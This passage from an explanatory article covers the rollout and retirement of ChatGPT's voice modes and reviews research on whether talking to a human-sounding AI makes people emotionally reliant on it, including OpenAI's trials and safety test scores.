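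OpenAI began rolling out live video and screen sharing on 12 December, seven months after the demonstration. Team subscribers and most Plus and Pro subscribers got access, with daily limits. OpenAI again excluded the EU, Switzerland, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein, but this time included Britain.

### What people had seen and what they got

The September release had the fast, expressive conversation shown in the May demonstration, but it couldn't use the phone's camera. In the demonstration, an OpenAI researcher pointed a phone at a maths problem on paper and the model helped to solve it. Van der Watt listed the missing camera feature and Sky voice as the main differences, and guessed that OpenAI was withholding vision to reduce the load on its servers. OpenAI never confirmed this, though it had said in June that it would release video separately.

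When video arrived, it worked much as OpenAI had shown. Willison introduced his chickens to it by name through his phone's camera, and later in the conversation it could tell which was which. By then such a feature was no longer unusual. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had impressed him the day before OpenAI's release, and he called the two equally impressive.

Competitors also caught up on speech between the demonstration and the September release. Kyutai released Moshi, and Google added spoken conversation to its Gemini chatbot. In July 2026, Engadget's *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to* described Advanced Voice Mode as a major upgrade over Siri and Alexa when it came out, with limitations that became more noticeable over time.

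Most of what OpenAI demonstrated in May 2024 therefore did reach the public, in stages and under tighter limits. Sky never returned.

### Replacement and retirement

On 8 July 2026, GPT-Live became the default voice system in ChatGPT for free and paying users. Advanced and Standard Voice Mode remained available in the settings. For GPT-Live, OpenAI added audio-specific safety tests and drew on its experience with Advanced Voice Mode. It still allowed only preset voices. The safeguards can still end a conversation, but they can also steer the model towards a safer answer while it is speaking, which is less abrupt than the 2024 approach of cutting the user off.

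OpenAI announced on 10 November 2026 that it would retire both older modes on 11 December. Anyone still using them will move to GPT-Live automatically and keep their earlier conversations, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Sets Dec. 11 Cutoff for ChatGPT’s Advanced and Standard Voice* (2026). OpenAI had planned to retire Standard Voice Mode in September 2025 but changed its mind after users objected. It now says that nearly everyone who talks to ChatGPT already uses GPT-Live and that voice use has nearly doubled since July, but it has published no user counts to support either claim.

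Advanced Voice Mode will remain partly in use after that date. *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month* (McNeal, 2026) reports that GPT-Live still cannot handle live video or screen sharing, so those features will keep running on the older system until it can. OpenAI has not said when they will move or how people will open them once "Advanced" is gone from the menu. Some business customers will also switch later, including those that need FedRAMP, the US government's security standard for cloud services, according to *Мінус два режими* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

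## Does talking to a human-sounding AI make people emotionally reliant on it?

Talking to a human-sounding AI probably doesn't make most people emotionally reliant on it, at least over a few weeks. In a month-long randomised trial, researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab found no significant difference in emotional dependence between people who spoke to ChatGPT through Advanced Voice Mode and people who typed. A small group of heavy users shows signs of what OpenAI calls emotional reliance, an unhealthy emotional dependence on an AI system. It is still unclear whether heavy use makes people dependent or whether people who are already struggling use ChatGPT more.

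### OpenAI's warning in 2024

OpenAI raised the concern in its GPT-4o system card, where it warned that a lifelike voice could encourage users to anthropomorphize the model, or attribute human traits such as feelings or intentions to it. Users might trust false answers more if they heard them in a convincing human voice. They might also form social relationships with the model and need less human company, which OpenAI thought could help lonely people but harm healthy relationships.

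OpenAI also thought long use could change people's manners, because the model lets users interrupt whenever they like, which would be rude between people. It worried, too, that a model that remembers personal details and completes tasks is easier to depend on as well as more useful.

The evidence behind these warnings was thin. During early testing, OpenAI noticed some testers talking as if they had a bond with the model, for example saying, "This is our last day together." OpenAI said such remarks seemed benign. It did not report how many testers made them or whether people who typed to the model said similar things. Testers might also have said them as a joke or out of politeness. OpenAI reported no test of emotional reliance comparable to its persuasion study. It released the feature and promised to study emotional reliance further.

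### Emotional conversations in ordinary use

The promised research appeared in 2025. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 3 million conversations for affective cues, which are signs of emotional engagement such as affectionate language or a request for comfort. A language model checked the conversations against 25 questions, such as whether ChatGPT had called the user "honey" or whether the user had sought support. No human read the conversations, to protect users' privacy. The model worked from transcripts, so it could not detect an affectionate tone of voice.

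The researchers paid particular attention to heavy users. Anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 users of Advanced Voice Mode on any day counted as a heavy user for the rest of the study. About 6,000 of them held more than 80% of their conversations in English, the only language the researchers analysed.

Even among these heavy users, emotional use was concentrated in a small group. Most users showed any given cue rarely or never. The cues appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

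The researchers also followed the heavy users for up to three months. In most cases, the share of conversations with a given cue stayed level or fell, but for a small number it rose. This is evidence against the idea that regular use makes most people steadily more reliant. The researchers could not tell whether the model or something else in the users' lives caused the increases.

In a survey with 4,076 responses, heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode were slightly more likely than randomly chosen users of the mode to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find talking to it more comfortable than talking face to face. Only a minority of either group held these views. Heavy users also reported slightly more distress when the model's voice or personality changed. The survey may have missed many typical users because it was voluntary and appeared only on the ChatGPT website, while Advanced Voice Mode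 was at first available only on phones.

In a separate, preliminary sample of 398,707 conversations from October and November 2024, most affective cues were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text.

Finding more emotion in voice conversations does not show that voice causes attachment, because users chose whether to type or speak. Someone who wants help with a spreadsheet will probably type, while someone who feels lonely at night may prefer to speak. Voice conversations would then contain more emotion even if the voice had no effect.

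In the same sample, affective cues were slightly more common in the less expressive Standard Voice Mode than in Advanced Voice Mode, which is evidence against the idea that a more human voice creates more attachment. Phang and colleagues suggested that people were not yet used to the newer mode. People who were already fond of a Standard voice may also have stayed with it.

### The randomised trial

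To separate the effect of the voice from the habits of people who choose it, researchers have to decide who gets which version. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, did this with 981 people over 28 days. They gave each participant a ChatGPT account with one of three settings:

- text only
- Advanced Voice Mode with a neutral, professional personality
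- Advanced Voice Mode with a more emotionally engaging personality than usual

They also assigned each participant one of three kinds of conversation. Some received personal prompts, such as reflecting on a treasured memory, others received practical ones, such as learning to budget, and the rest could talk about anything. This made nine groups of about 109 people each. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and completed questionnaires about loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

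In March 2025, the researchers reported a small advantage for voice. With time of use held constant, voice users scored 0.07 points lower than text users on loneliness, on a scale from 1 to 4, and 0.11 points lower on emotional dependence, on a scale from 1 to 5. Both differences are less than 3% of the scale's range. The advantage faded with heavy use. Heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less and reported more problematic use than heavy users of text.

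The researchers revised their conclusion in October 2025. The abstract of the new version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects from the type of voice or conversation. The March result should therefore not count as evidence that voice protects people from loneliness or dependence.

There was already reason to be cautious about the March result because it holds time of use constant, which means comparing voice and text users who spent equally long with ChatGPT. An engaging voice might itself make people talk for longer, and if the extra time made them more dependent, this comparison would hide the harm. Phang and colleagues report a finding that fits this concern, though it doesn't prove that the voice prolonged use. Among the tenth of participants who used ChatGPT most, the most common setting was the engaging voice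 with no assigned topic.

In both versions of the study, people who used ChatGPT more did worse, whichever setting they had. The heaviest users socialised less at the end than at the start and reported more dependence and problematic use. The correlation between time spent using ChatGPT and the change in socialising was −0.22, so time spent accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change.

The researchers did not randomise how long participants used ChatGPT, so this pattern may not be cause and effect. People who socialised less at the start tended to use ChatGPT slightly more. Fang and colleagues adjusted for these starting scores and still found that longer use predicted less socialising, but this adjustment cannot account for later events. For example, a participant who went through a breakup in the second week might talk to ChatGPT more and see fewer friends, without either causing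 the other.

The trial also helps explain why affective cues were so common in voice conversations outside the laboratory. Phang and colleagues concluded that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. When the researchers assigned people to voice or text, they found no clear evidence that voice users showed more emotion than text users. The engaging voice produced more affective cues than the neutral one, but people did not clearly show more emotion in response. ChatGPT's written replies contained more affective cues than either voice.

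This explanation is convincing for the average participant but less so for the people most at risk. Nearly 70% of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice feature, and those in the voice groups could not choose the voice they heard. Most did little more than the required five minutes a day, or 140 minutes over the whole study. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a 28-day ChatGPT trial with the same design, in which people who could choose their topics used an average of 9.6% of their conversations for emotional support. A voice that has little effect on people like these could still affect someone who talks to it for hours every evening.

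Several other features of the trial limit what it can establish:

- **There was no group without a chatbot.** Participants ended the month less lonely on average, but also socialising less, and the trial cannot show whether ChatGPT had anything to do with either change.
- **The first measurement of dependence came late.** Participants first answered the questions on dependence and problematic use after a week with ChatGPT. If the voice had an immediate effect, the starting score would already have included it.
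- **Most recruits did not complete the study.** The researchers recruited 2,539 people, and only 39% of them finished.
- **OpenAI helped to run it.** Four of the eleven authors worked for the company whose product they were testing. The team did register its main questions in advance, which makes it harder to report only the convenient results.

### Independent studies

The independent studies closest to this question do not compare voice with text, but some fill gaps in the trial. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) included a group that did not use AI. For 21 days, 183 people either chatted daily with Replika, a companionship app, or played word games. Chatting had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). With so few people, though,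 the study could easily have missed a small effect.

It also found that participants with a stronger desire for social contact attributed more human traits to Replika, and that participants who attributed more human traits to it reported a greater effect on their dealings with other people. This may explain why people react differently. A lifelike voice might matter most to people who want more social contact, but the study did not test this.

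Longer research supports the idea that isolation can lead to chatbot use. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. On a broad measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used social chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. But on a single question about emotional isolation, greater chatbot use did predict more loneliness. The broad measure is more stable, so the evidence that loneliness comes first is somewhat stronger, though each may contribute to the other.

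People can also grow more attached to AI when they deliberately use it for social and emotional conversations. In Microsoft's *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, 89 people did this for five weeks with ChatGPT or another AI tool, at the researchers' encouragement, and reported significantly more attachment to AI. The study was exploratory, and feeling attached to AI is not the same as depending on it in a harmful way.

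Researchers studying voice assistants among older people have mostly looked for benefits. The review *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a study of 291 older adults who lived alone, in which those who often used an AI smart speaker were less lonely after two months. In a smaller study, 50 older people with chronic pain used voice routines twice a day for 12 weeks, and loneliness fell significantly among those given an enhanced version. These results suggest that regular conversation with a machine can comfort isolated people. They provide little evidence about dependence, and testing a smart speaker is a poor substitute for testing GPT-4o's expressive voice.

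The wider research on dependence is weak too. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (Yan, 2026) assessed 22 empirical studies of dependence on conversational AI and related problems. Yan rated the evidence from 16 studies as weaker and from six as moderate, and rated none higher. These are one reviewer's judgements, and the review was not systematic.

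### Emotional reliance and GPT-Live

OpenAI's trial tested Advanced Voice Mode, so its results may not apply to GPT-Live, which imitates a human listener more closely. Before releasing the new system, OpenAI tested how both systems responded to users who showed signs of emotional reliance. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) gives these scores, where higher means safer:

| Test prompts | Advanced Voice Mode | GPT-Live-1 | Advanced Voice Mode mini | GPT-Live-1 mini |
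|---|---|---|---|---|
| From real users | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Synthetic | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

The real prompts came from users who had agreed to share their recordings. OpenAI chose difficult cases, so the scores do not measure how often either system responds badly in normal use. On these prompts, the main GPT-Live model scored lower than its predecessor in only one of six categories, emotional reliance.

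OpenAI described the drop from 0.88 to 0.82 as not statistically significant, meaning it could be due to chance, but this doesn't show that the two systems are equally safe. If the score is the share of acceptable replies, a difference of this size would normally become significant with about 270 prompts per model. OpenAI did not publish the number of prompts, but it was probably no more than a few hundred, too few to rule out a real decline. OpenAI had also built the test around situations that Advanced Voice Mode handled imperfectly, which should have made it easier for a new model to look better.

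GPT-Live did much better than its predecessor on the synthetic prompts, which OpenAI generated from its own safety policies and converted into speech. These results show that the model has learned to handle clear examples of what the policies describe. The real prompts were often more ambiguous, with longer histories and users who kept pushing for an unsafe answer. Emotional reliance develops over many conversations, so the results on real prompts are probably a better measure of it, even though those scores are uncertain.

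Both tests assessed individual replies, so neither measured whether users became reliant. A model could give an acceptable reply every time while a user gradually came to prefer it to their friends.

Safeguards that act during a conversation have the same problem. GPT-Live's can steer or end the conversation, play a spoken safety message, or show sources of support on the screen. These could help when a user asks the model to replace their therapist or encourages it to declare its love, but they are less suited to a habit made up of hundreds of harmless conversations.

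Long-term monitoring would be more useful. In its launch announcement, OpenAI promised to measure emotional reliance over longer periods and use the results to improve its safeguards, but it did not specify what it would measure or when it would publish the findings.

### Protests over retired voices

When OpenAI announced in 2025 that it would retire Standard Voice Mode, some users reacted as if they were losing something personal. One user, who had listened to the voice Cove for over a year, felt "devastated" and called it one of the most comforting parts of ChatGPT, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI brings back Standard Voice Mode after ChatGPT users pushed back hard*. Another wrote of being "in the grieving state" in *Advanced voice versus standard voice*, a discussion on OpenAI's community forum. When OpenAI dropped the plan, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, acknowledged that Standard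 Voice Mode was "special to many", according to InternetUA.

These users were defending the less human-sounding voice. The Cove listener found Advanced Voice Mode over-acted, like "a melodramatic stage actor", and thought it seemed more artificial the more it imitated human speech. This listener valued calm and consistency over realism. The complaint fits the finding that affective cues were slightly more common in Standard Voice Mode.

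Other objections were practical. The forum post *Concern* came from a user who talked to ChatGPT while driving and had connected it to accounting and note-taking software. Advanced Voice Mode gave this user shallower answers and did not work with those connections. Someone can be angry about losing a product they need for work without being emotionally reliant on it.

Protests resumed in November 2026, when OpenAI announced the retirement of both older modes. TechRadar's *‘I’m beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me’* described the protesters as a small but vocal group. The organiser of the petition *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026) runs an online community of more than 1,100 members. They are a tiny fraction of the people who talk to ChatGPT, but their number doesn't indicate how many people feel attached to a voice, since most who do would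 probably never join a campaign.

The petition also asks supporters not to focus on ChatGPT as a romantic partner or only companion, or on being unable to cope without a particular voice, because this could turn the discussion towards AI safety. It recommends writing about work, accessibility and subscriptions instead. Public comments from this campaign may therefore understate emotional reliance. The organiser seems to have seen or expected such messages, but the petition doesn't show how common they were.

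People have protested just as strongly over a model they mostly knew through text. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT's model menu in August 2025, restored it after complaints and retired it again in February 2026. More than 20,000 people signed a petition to bring it back, according to GovTech's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?*. OpenAI (2026) said some subscribers had wanted more time to move their creative work to another model. People can become attached to a chatbot's style and familiarity without hearing it speak, so distress over a retired voice is not good evidence that the voice created the attachment.
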